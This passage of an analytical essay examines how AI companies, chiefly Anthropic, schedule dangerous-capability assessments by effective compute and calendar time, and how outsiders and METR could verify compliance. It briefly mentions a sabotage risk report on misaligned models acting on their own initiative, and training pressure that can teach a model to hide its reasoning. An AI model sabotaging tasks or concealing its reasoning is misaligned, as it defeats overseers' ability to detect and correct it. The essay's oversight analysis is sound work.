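Suppose also that the company trained its last assessed model by the old method with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and now trains a model by the new method with the same number. If its staff measured the saving in trial runs of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, they would estimate that effective compute had doubled, when it had actually grown tenfold. If the company tests after every fourfold increase, they would wrongly conclude that no test was due.

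Staff can avoid this mistake by measuring the finished model and reading its effective compute off the old method's curve, but they still have to choose a baseline. Suppose the last assessed model used 10<sup>24</sup> operations and the next one uses 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, both with the new method. On the new method's curve, effective compute has grown by a factor of three, so no assessment is due. On the old method's curve, it has grown by a factor of 4.4, because the new method's saving grew between the two runs, and an assessment is overdue.

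The choice affects the safety buffer too. If testers place an alarm sixfold below the threshold on the old curve, a company using the new method covers that distance with 3.8 times as much compute. A fourfold interval measured on the new curve would exceed the buffer, even though four is less than six. The interval and the buffer are comparable only if staff measure both against the same method.

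Gundlach and colleagues found a larger discrepancy for Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of successively larger models of this kind grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate the paper uses for notable models, effective compute quadruples in about nine months on the LSTM baseline and almost twelve on the Transformer baseline.

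An AI company would have little reason to use LSTMs as its baseline today. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare each new model with what their previous year's methods could have done. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the newer model, so the effective-compute multiple is ten. If the company instead tested the 2026 methods with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the resulting model might match only what the 2025 methods could do with 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Multiplying that 2.5-fold saving by the threefold growth in compute gives an effective-compute multiple of 7.5.

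Davidson prefers the smaller-scale comparison for forecasting how fast AI could improve itself if compute stayed fixed. For an assessment schedule, the full-scale comparison is the right one, because the full-size model is the one that might be dangerous. A recent baseline also keeps the error over a single interval fairly small. But because each round uses a new baseline, multiples from successive rounds no longer multiply into a meaningful total, so staff cannot use them to track how far a model has advanced since they set an alarm several rounds earlier.

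Staff also cannot calculate the gain by multiplying the compute savings from individual improvements. When Gundlach and colleagues did this for the changes between an LSTM and a modern Transformer, they predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold saving. The prediction was 2.7 times the actual saving, an error larger than OpenAI's twofold interval between assessments.

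### Better designs, better data and borrowed ability

Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, do not look very different as algorithms. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's training recipe should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. New network designs and optimizers seem unlikely to account for all of that gain.

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for most algorithmic progress. Developers once trained on nearly raw web pages. They now filter those pages heavily and add synthetic text written by other models, often to teach particular skills. Millidge also sees signs that model designs and optimizers have begun to matter more, such as the new optimizer Muon starting to replace the usual one.

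Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the gains from data and training recipes separately. They took a public recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

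Together, the two improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 44. The combined gain is well below the estimates from observational studies. The experiment left out synthetic data and improvements that pay off only in large runs, so it probably underestimates the total. It may also overstate the role of data, because bad text takes up capacity that a large model can spare more easily than a small one. Patel and Han add that counting saved operations undervalues work on network designs, much of which made very large training runs possible.

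These distinctions matter to an assessment schedule because a loss-based measure works better for some gains than for others. It works well for better designs and optimizers. If the training data and the test text stay the same, a lower loss means that the new method gets more out of each operation. Gundlach and colleagues measured their savings this way. Even for these gains, a lower loss does not always mean greater skill. In Patel and Han's experiment, the NeoX recipe did worse than the older GPT-2 recipe on the benchmarks at 10<sup>19</sup> operations but better on loss.

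Loss only partly measures the benefit of better data, because the improvement in loss depends on how closely the test text resembles the new training data. Patel and Han abandoned loss for this reason and compared benchmark scores instead.

But scores also depend on the choice of benchmark. Models trained on The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than models trained on an older set of ordinary web pages, probably because the benchmarks were mostly English multiple-choice questions. The ranking might have been reversed on a programming test.

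Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a stronger one, causes a different problem because the size of the gain depends on which training runs are counted. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if the developer counts only DistilBERT's training run, but the two runs together use about 3% more compute than the teacher's alone.

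A loss-based measure may estimate the small model's ability correctly, since the model predicts text about as well as its teacher. The error is to treat the compute saving as a general improvement in method. Epoch AI explains that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability, but does not let a company that has already used 10<sup>25</sup> operations on its best model reach a higher level with another 10<sup>25</sup>. A slightly weaker copy of a teacher the company has already assessed should bring few surprises, however large its apparent efficiency gain, but a copy of a competitor's model could be much more capable than anything the company has tested. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress, which makes sense for measuring progress in methods, but a company cannot leave them out of its assessments.

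### When compute stops growing

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic said that many of them took "considerably less", and the figure includes post-training.

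Sam McCandlish, who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling law and later co-founded Anthropic with him, also said that compute tracks progress in the strongest models less closely than outsiders expect, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He said that a regulatory threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. McCandlish still regards compute as an important foundation of AI research.

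These statements describe one company, which believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. "Most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Still, the statements contrast sharply with 2012–2023, when growth in compute contributed more to progress than better algorithms did. Savings that grow with scale cannot explain much progress if training runs hardly get bigger. Epoch AI had already noticed that capabilities were improving without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely cause.

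A schedule that counted only operations would now miss most of the growth it was meant to track. Suppose a company must assess its models after each fourfold increase in compute, and each year its training runs use half again as many operations while its methods become six times more efficient. If the schedule counted only operations, the first assessment would come after about three years and five months. But the company's effective compute grows ninefold a year, so the first assessment should come after about seven and a half months, and five would be due before the first one on the operations-only schedule.

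Effective compute solves that problem only if the company can measure the sixfold gain. The same company would need its first assessment after fifteen months if the gain were twofold a year, the low end of Ho's range, and after less than four months if it were fiftyfold, the high end. A company can narrow the range for its own models, since it knows exactly how much compute it used and can retrain its old recipe at moderate scales. But to check the figure at full scale, it would have to use several times the new model's compute on a recipe it has already abandoned.

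## Post-training gains and the use of calendar time

Because Anthropic's 2024 definition of effective compute left out post-training, a company could make a model much better at mathematics or programming a year after its pretraining ended and record no growth in effective compute. Anthropic used calendar time, measured in months, to account for such improvements.

### How a finished model improves

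*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts these post-training enhancements into five kinds. A developer can teach a model to use tools, such as a calculator or a web browser. A user can write a better prompt, for instance by adding a few solved examples. A scaffold, a program built around the model, can run it in a loop, store its notes and hand sub-tasks to other copies. The model can also produce many answers and submit the best one. The developer can also fine-tune the model on better data, including exercises that the model wrote and a computer checked.

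Some of these methods need extra training, while others need only more computation when the model is used. Reinforcement learning now often involves both, because the reasoning models it produces generate long reasoning before answering. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the pretraining compute, sometimes less than 0.01%, so many people besides the original developer can afford it. Long answers and repeated attempts increase the compute used per question, but a single user's total is still tiny compared with pretraining.

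Total training compute can fall while a company's models improve. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare enhancements that help with different tasks, so they converted each improvement into training compute. An enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match its benefit. The calculation has four steps:

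1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

They used only results from other papers, which seldom covered enough models to draw a curve for step 3, so they often settled for a lower bound. For example, researchers had fine-tuned a model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. Toolformer took about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to train, and it outperformed GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>, on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had about 20 times the compute, so the gain was more than 20-fold.

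In other cases they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. For example, one team found a better way to train a verifier, a model that picks the best of many answers, and this raised the score on a mathematics test by 8 percentage points. A model with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher, so the 8-point gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by 200<sup>8/20</sup>, or about 8.

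The table gives some of the results. The training cost is a share of the pretraining compute.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training cost | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | About 9 or more on several benchmarks | None | 10x |
| An agent scaffold | More than 10 on a programming test | None | 80x |
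| A verifier choosing among 100 answers | More than 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200x |
| Better feedback for the verifier | About 8 on mathematics | 0.001% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science; more than 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions | More than 130 on some language tests; none on many | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements they studied had a gain above 5, and many had one above 20.

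These figures are rough, and several likely errors make them too high. Researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their method does best and the comparisons with bigger models that flatter it. The bigger model may also have been trained inefficiently. For example, the ninefold gain from step-by-step reasoning came from a comparison with the largest version of Google's PaLM, which was trained on too little text for its size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with data from newer models, they found smaller gains.

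A huge gain can also mean that extra compute hardly helps with the task. On one mathematics benchmark, the straight-line method put the gain from fine-tuning on scientific papers at 1,700. The figure rose to 1.2 million when the model also generated many answers and submitted the most common one. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high. For some tasks the gain is meaningless, because a model without a scaffold cannot browse the web or run code, however much compute went into its training. This is true of tests of autonomous replication, in which an agent has to do things like set up a server, so the metric fails for one of the main dangers covered by Anthropic's 2023 policy.

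Controlled experiments would help with some of these problems. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes one in which researchers added improvements to a scaled-down GPT-2 and used the model's loss to calculate the gains. That method suits changes to pretraining, but researchers have to judge a new tool or a better prompt by how well the model performs on tasks.

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the set was informative, which seems fair. The survey is good evidence that one cheap technique can help more on some benchmark than a fivefold increase in compute, but weak evidence about how much such a technique helps in general.

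### Gains against a sixfold buffer

Under Anthropic's original sixfold buffer, a gain of 20 would put a model that had just set off the alarm at more than three times the threshold. Toolformer's gains ranged from none on translation to more than 7 on a set of general questions and more than 20 on arithmetic. Either of the last two gains would exceed the buffer. To know whether the buffer was big enough, Anthropic would have had to know which kind of task a future technique would help with.

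The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because a technique that testers already use, such as asking a model to reason step by step, cannot use up the buffer afterwards. Only techniques that the testers missed, or that someone invents later, can. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended testing with the best enhancements available, treating the result as a lower bound and keeping a buffer for later improvements. They also suspected diminishing returns, so that two techniques each worth a factor of 10 on the same task would together be worth much less than a factor of 100.

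Whether the buffer is large enough therefore depends on how quickly new gains arrive. At Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold a year, post-training alone would take about 20 months to use up a factor of six. But the estimate has little evidence behind it, and Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, suspected that it was too high. Eli and Joel, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to extend the 2023 survey into a yearly rate as part of risk assessment work for the organisation SaferAI. They got only "very rough estimates", acknowledged a lot of guesswork and concluded that the data were insufficient. They recommended experiments on how enhancements combine, and on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities.

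Anthropic noted in 2023 that more dangerous models might need a larger buffer because of the pace of post-training research. In 2024 the company said it left headroom in case a customer fine-tuned a model, or a thief improved a stolen one, in the months after a test. It added that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

### The jump from reasoning models

A yearly average also hides how uneven the gains are over time. The clearest case is the arrival of reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score. By this estimate, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pretraining compute to match o1 on a set of difficult science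 questions.

Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train than the models they were based on, so a company that counted operations would have recorded a multiple of 1.2 at most, well short of even a twofold interval. The central estimate, a tenfold gain, is larger than Anthropic's sixfold buffer.

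Epoch AI called its estimates highly uncertain. It had few data points and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on. Its benchmarks also favour questions whose answers a computer can check, which is where reinforcement learning works best. About a tenth of the benchmarks in its wider collection showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models gained little at writing fiction or at guessing where someone took a photograph.

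This unevenness probably extends to dangerous skills. Cyberattacks look like the kind of task that reasoning training improves, because a computer can check whether an exploit breaks into a test machine. Nobody can check advice on a failed laboratory procedure so quickly. If that is right, a single figure for post-training progress would understate the growth in cyberattack skills and overstate the growth in laboratory troubleshooting skills.

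### More computation at the time of use

Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training and longer thinking each accounted for about half of the gain. Because the two factors multiply, a tenfold gain would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each. The evidence for this split comes from one Anthropic model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. With extended thinking, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as much text, and the gain tended to be larger when it was allowed to write more.

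Letting a model make more attempts at each problem can improve its performance more than a large increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues cite a programming experiment in which a model with 300 million parameters made a million attempts at each problem. It beat a 9-billion-parameter model that had taken 100 times as much compute to train but made only a thousand attempts.

A model's compute-equivalent gain depends on how much its user is willing to spend. If testers allow a model ten attempts and an attacker can pay for ten thousand, the assessment is already out of date when it ends, even if no one has developed a new technique. To fix this, testers would have to use a budget similar to the attacker's, or measure how scores rise with spending and extrapolate, rather than test more often.

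### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or reveals it

If post-training only brings out abilities that a model already has, thorough testers could find them all in the first assessment, and later rounds would add little. But a company has to test again, even after a thorough first round, if post-training creates new abilities. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* examined in 2025 whether post-training does create new abilities, because the question was still open.

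Later evidence suggests that reinforcement learning improves both how a model formats its answers and how well it reasons. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that a short run mostly teaches a model to present its answers in the right format. About 86% of the strengthening of the model's internal features happened in the first 50 steps. Accuracy then seemed to level off at 30%, but it rose to 40.8% when the researchers resumed training from that point for 2,000 more steps. They regard this as a modest but real improvement in reasoning. Testers who had stopped training at the apparent plateau would have missed it and reported the lower figure.

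Pretraining still affects how well a model performs after post-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers pretrained small models with a range of compute budgets and then fine-tuned them on puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with stronger pretraining stayed ahead after fine-tuning. A compute interval is therefore still informative when a company post-trains each new model in the same way, but it becomes misleading when the method changes.

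Some developers also add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial reasoning problems, mid-training plus reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar tasks, with the same compute. Anthropic's 2024 policy does not mention such a stage. If staff measured effective compute before mid-training, they would miss its benefit, which a later measurement might include.

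### Counting months instead

Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment once "six months' worth" of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The company used calendar months because it had no metric, but a footnote on which methods qualified linked to Davidson and colleagues' survey, which estimates the compute-equivalent gain from such methods. Anthropic thus knew about compute-equivalent gain and chose not to rely on it. This was reasonable because the individual estimates were unreliable.

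The calendar rule covered existing models as well as new ones. Anthropic might therefore have to retest a model that had been on sale for months with unchanged parameters, because a better prompt or scaffold could have made it more capable. A fixed date also has the advantage of needing no baseline, test set or fitted curve. The disadvantage is that the time between tests stays the same whatever researchers discover.

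Suppose a company keeps the same pretrained model for a year. On January 1, an assessment finds that the model's effective compute is a factor of eight below a threshold, and the alarm is set at a factor of six. In the first half of the year, staff find slightly better prompts, which give a gain of 1.2 (an invented figure). In the second half, they develop a new reinforcement-learning method, which they finish at the end of August. It gives a gain of 10, which is Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning models.

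| | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-equivalent gain | 1.2 | 10 |
| Position at the end | 6.7-fold below the threshold | 1.5-fold past the threshold |
| Effective-compute multiple of the pretrained model | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment due | July 1 | January 1 |

The July assessment finds almost nothing new. The model crosses the threshold at the end of August, four months before the next assessment is due. A company with a working metric and a fourfold interval could have skipped the July round and tested in August. With a three-month clause, it would have had to test on October 1, one month after the model crossed the threshold.

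Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could order a full assessment at any time, which was a partial remedy. Staff would surely notice a tenfold gain, so the officer would probably hear of it. But the officer was not required to order an assessment, and no outsider could have objected if the officer had decided to wait.

### From three months to six

When Anthropic doubled the original three-month interval in October 2024, it explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods. This is plausible, because if a round takes about a month, which was Anthropic's target, a team spends a third of its time on rounds when it tests every three months and a sixth when it tests every six.

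Anthropic estimates that post-training gains triple a model's effective compute each year, which means multiplying it by about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. Waiting six months between assessments instead of three therefore allows effective compute to grow by an extra factor of about 1.3. The longer interval is worthwhile if the extra preparation lets testers bring out at least that much more of the model's ability. This is quite possible, because Anthropic's testers believed they had substantially under-elicited Claude 3 Opus, but Anthropic published no measurement of the improvement.

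A model could grow by just under fourfold in effective compute and also accumulate three months of post-training gains before its next assessment was due. The combined increase would be about 5.3-fold, slightly below the sixfold buffer. With six months of gains, it would be 6.9-fold, which exceeds the buffer. Anthropic dropped the buffer in the same revision, so the new schedule broke no stated rule, but it allowed models to advance further between assessments.

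The average rate also understates the change. In the worked example, the longer interval left a dangerous model undetected for four months instead of one. Better elicitation in July would not have helped, because the new method did not exist yet.

Stein-Perlman called the new schedule weaker than the original. His more specific objection was that Anthropic had not firmly promised even six months.

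### What "six months' worth" means

The phrase, like Google DeepMind's "3 months of fine-tuning progress", could refer to elapsed time or to an amount of progress. Anthropic's remark about calendar time favours elapsed time. The difference would matter if research sped up. If post-training gains rose from threefold to ninefold a year, the progress that used to take six months would take three. A company that counted progress would then test after three months, while one that counted elapsed time would wait six, by which time the gains would be threefold instead of the 1.7-fold that six months used to bring.

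It is also unclear whose methods count as "accumulated". If a company did no elicitation research for half a year, other researchers would still have published techniques, and anyone who had stolen the model could use them, though the company might argue that nothing had accumulated.

It was also unclear whether the assessment had to begin or end by the deadline. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* read the 2023 clause as requiring each round to finish within three months of the last. Such a deadline is awkward when nobody knows how long a round will take, and the commenter thought it had probably caused Anthropic's three-day overrun. The commenter read the new policy as requiring a round to start by the six-month mark. Anthropic hoped to finish within about a month, so the results might arrive after about seven months.

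Stein-Perlman also pointed out that Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due but did not say how often. If it checked every two months, it might check at five and a half months, find nothing due, and not check again until seven and a half months. By then, post-training gains growing threefold a year would have reached a factor of 2.

An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already required what Stein-Perlman was asking for, a full assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was surely the intention, but he wanted a sentence he could cite when comparing companies, and he invited Anthropic to write one. Anthropic did not change the wording in the May 2025 version. The matter lapsed in February 2026, when the company rewrote the policy around published risk reports.

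## How the rule was applied and what outsiders could check

Zach Stein-Perlman could argue with Anthropic about the wording of its deadlines because the policy was public. Checking whether the company kept to its fourfold interval is harder because it requires internal figures. Outsiders have had to rely on Anthropic's remarks about particular models and, since 2025, on METR's accounts of data that Anthropic shared with it in confidence.

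### What Anthropic said about particular models

In May 2024, eight months after its policy took effect, Anthropic described how it was applying the rule. It tested frontier models before release if they had "reached 4x the compute of our most recently tested model", checking for autonomy, cyberattack skills and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It applied the same threshold to unfinished models, and it cited its tests of Claude 3 Opus as the most recent. It did not say what multiple Opus had reached, how staff had calculated it, or whether any model had reached the threshold during training.

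That description omits the word "effective." Taken literally, it would not require a test for a model with twice the compute and three times the efficiency of the last one, even though effective compute had grown sixfold. Anthropic was probably using shorthand, since its policy still specified effective compute, but only someone inside the company could have known whether its staff were tracking raw or effective compute.

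By October 2024 Anthropic had also published an overview of its assessment of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But published assessments are weak evidence that a company is following an interval, because a company that tests every major release will usually satisfy a fourfold rule without calculating effective compute. The rule matters when staff decide that a model doesn't need a full assessment, or when a long training run passes the fourfold mark weeks before it ends. Outsiders who see only the tests that took place can't tell whether a model passed the mark without being tested.

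Anthropic came closer to disclosing a multiple in 2025, in a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own initiative. One argument was that Claude Opus 4 did not differ much from its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so experience with the older model was a guide to the newer one. To support this, Anthropic (2025) included in the private version "a coarse estimate of the effective compute scale-up" between the two models. In the public version, Anthropic says only that the models were similar enough to rule out dramatic differences in capabilities or reasoning style.

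This report used effective compute as part of its case that a model was safe, as well as to decide when to test it. An error in the estimate would therefore have done more damage than delaying an assessment. If the true multiple had been much higher than estimated, experience with Sonnet 3.7 would have been weaker evidence about Opus 4, and readers of the public version could not have noticed.

The report also listed thirteen claims that had to remain true for its conclusions to cover later models. One was that progress is gradual. This claim would be in doubt if a new model's pretraining brought gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute, or if the model went through at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as the previous one. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

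A reader can infer that Anthropic either did not consider Opus 4.1 a fivefold jump from Opus 4 or had looked into the jump and was satisfied. Readers can't infer the other two models' multiples from their exclusion, because a model could fail any of the thirteen conditions. The fivefold limit was also separate from the policy's interval, which was still fourfold. A model 4.5 times ahead would have needed a new assessment under the policy but could have stayed within the scope of the report.

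The separate limit on reinforcement learning improved on the policy's unit, which left out post-training. The limit is counted in episodes, a rough measure, since a thousand short puzzles count the same as a thousand day-long programming projects. But a model like o3, which gained most of its advantage from reinforcement learning, would be much more likely to exceed this limit than a limit based on pretraining alone.

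### The lapses Anthropic reported

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after the policy's first year and published the results in October 2024. The lapses it reported included a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

Another lapse concerned the safety buffer. In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, the tests "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer" that the policy required. Staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic saw little immediate risk in this because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. This is hard to reconcile with its warning five months earlier that new models had emergent capabilities. Both claims can be true if only a few capabilities improve abruptly, but the buffer was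 meant to guard against those capabilities.

The fourth lapse was more technical. Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy specified for testing autonomy without first updating the policy, which could be read as requiring an update before such a change. The company thought the new tasks tested the same ability better, which is plausible, since it had called the originals placeholders.

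Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, and none of the lapses looks serious. But it dealt with three of the four by changing the policy. It lengthened the deadline, removed the ambiguity about tasks and acknowledged that it could not predict the buffer with confidence. For the fourth, poor elicitation, it changed only its practice, by introducing a system to track such gaps. Each change may have been sensible, but together they show that a voluntary rule does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it after failing to meet it.

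The list includes no failure to test at a fourfold increase, perhaps because there was none. But the review gave no multiples, so readers had to trust that staff had calculated them correctly. People inside the company knew more. According to its May 2024 account, Anthropic shared evaluation reports with all employees, and its Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote up its concerns about elicitation for the board. Anthropic also summarised those concerns in a report to the US Department of Commerce.

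### What an outsider would need

An outsider needs the company's baseline curve, its test set and the new model's loss to recalculate an effective-compute multiple. To judge whether an assessment was on time, the outsider also needs the date the multiple reached four. OpenAI and Anthropic have published parts of this information.

| Needed for the check | Closest published equivalent | What it leaves out |
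|---|---|---|
| Baseline curve of loss against compute | OpenAI's 2023 curve for GPT-4; both companies' 2026 charts of loss over time | The 2023 curve describes one old training method; the 2026 charts do not show compute |
| Test set | OpenAI's statement that it used its own codebase | The text itself |
| New model's loss | The points on the 2026 charts | A scale that both companies share |
| Date the multiple reached four | The dates of the models on the charts | When an unfinished model passed the mark |

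Anthropic's chart appeared in December 2026, more than three years after the company first promised to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and nearly ten months after it dropped that promise in a policy rewrite. Kaplan published the chart in reply to Pachocki's chart for OpenAI and said that labs rarely share this kind of data. According to Faisal, it runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Outsiders can now see that Anthropic's loss kept falling, but not how much compute was used for each point.

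Companies have a commercial reason to withhold these figures. If a company reveals that its model reached a certain loss with a third of the compute a rival would need, the rival learns that a method three times as efficient exists and roughly how much effort it is worth spending to find it. A full curve would also show whether the advantage grows with scale. Anthropic cited the danger of misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for redactions in its pilot report, and again in its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6.

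Keeping methods secret may also serve safety, because a rival that learns of a better method may catch up faster and push the whole industry to hurry. This argument could be right, but it is hard for outsiders to assess because it always favours the company's commercial interest.

Both arguments are stronger for the baseline curve than for the multiple. A rounded multiple between two models already on sale, such as "about three", doesn't reveal how the company achieved the gain, and rivals can make their own guess at it from benchmark scores. The public could still use it to check whether an assessment was due. A rival that also knew how much compute each model took could calculate the gain in efficiency by dividing the multiple by the ratio of the two amounts of compute. A company could reveal less by stating only whether the multiple was above or below four.

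METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged it appropriate for Anthropic to redact the effective-compute estimate for Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, because METR thought disclosure could plausibly help competitors and would do little for transparency or safety. Yet METR found that these were the only redactions whose content mattered to its assessment of the report's claims. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public statement that it had shared such an estimate.

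### Estimates from public information

Without the company's figures, outsiders estimate training compute from the company's supply of chips or from remarks about cost, then guess how much the methods have improved. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models had typically been too high, but this is the company's own account and it came without a figure for each model. Anthropic had made a similar correction in early 2025, when it said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

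An outsider who overestimates a model's compute may see a breach where there was none or miss a real one. Suppose the last assessed model took 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the new one took 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and better methods added a factor of 1.5. Effective compute has therefore grown threefold, so no assessment is due. An outsider who puts the new model at 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> will think that compute alone has grown sixfold and accuse the company of breaking its rule. Now suppose the new model really took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, five times as much as the old one, but the outsider puts the old one at 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Compute then seems to have grown by a factor of only 1.7, and the outsider misses a real breach. If both estimates are too high by the same factor, the ratio is still correct, but outsiders cannot count on this because they have better information about some models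 than about others.

Kaplan's ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for most of the Claude models released in 2026 does not show how far apart any two of them were in compute. Two models that took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would both be below it but differ by a factor of 4.5. Readers also had to guess which models the ceiling covered. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov said that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below it, Opus 5.0 was possibly below it and Opus 5.5 was probably above it.

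Unreleased models leave a bigger gap in what outsiders can check. Anthropic's rule applied to models in training, whether or not the company ever sold them, and outsiders usually learn about unreleased models late or not at all. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released Claude models alone are consistent with one large jump and otherwise steady progress, but that this interpretation no longer holds once the internal models are included.

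### What METR saw and could not publish

METR has had far more access than other outsiders. Its *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them between October 2025 and November 2026. The reviews show what an evaluator can check from inside a company and how much of that is made public.

In the first review, METR asked how Anthropic had calculated the effective-compute increase between models. Anthropic first gave it a small amount of information about the method. Later it explained how it estimated compute multipliers and said whether Opus 4's final score on SWE-Bench, a test of software engineering, was in line with predictions from early in its reinforcement learning. This comparison was useful because a score far from the prediction could have meant that the model had advanced more than Anthropic thought. METR saw the effective-compute figure and the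 explanation, but it could not directly verify the estimates and had to trust the measurements behind them.

Another part of the same review shows why verification matters. Anthropic had told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An effective-compute multiple could easily contain a similar mistake, even if nobody is dishonest, because a 1% error in loss can decide whether a test is due.

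METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

METR got much more access in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. According to a passage from METR that Mowshowitz quotes, the data included figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning,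 scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. That is most of what an outsider would need to check a multiple.

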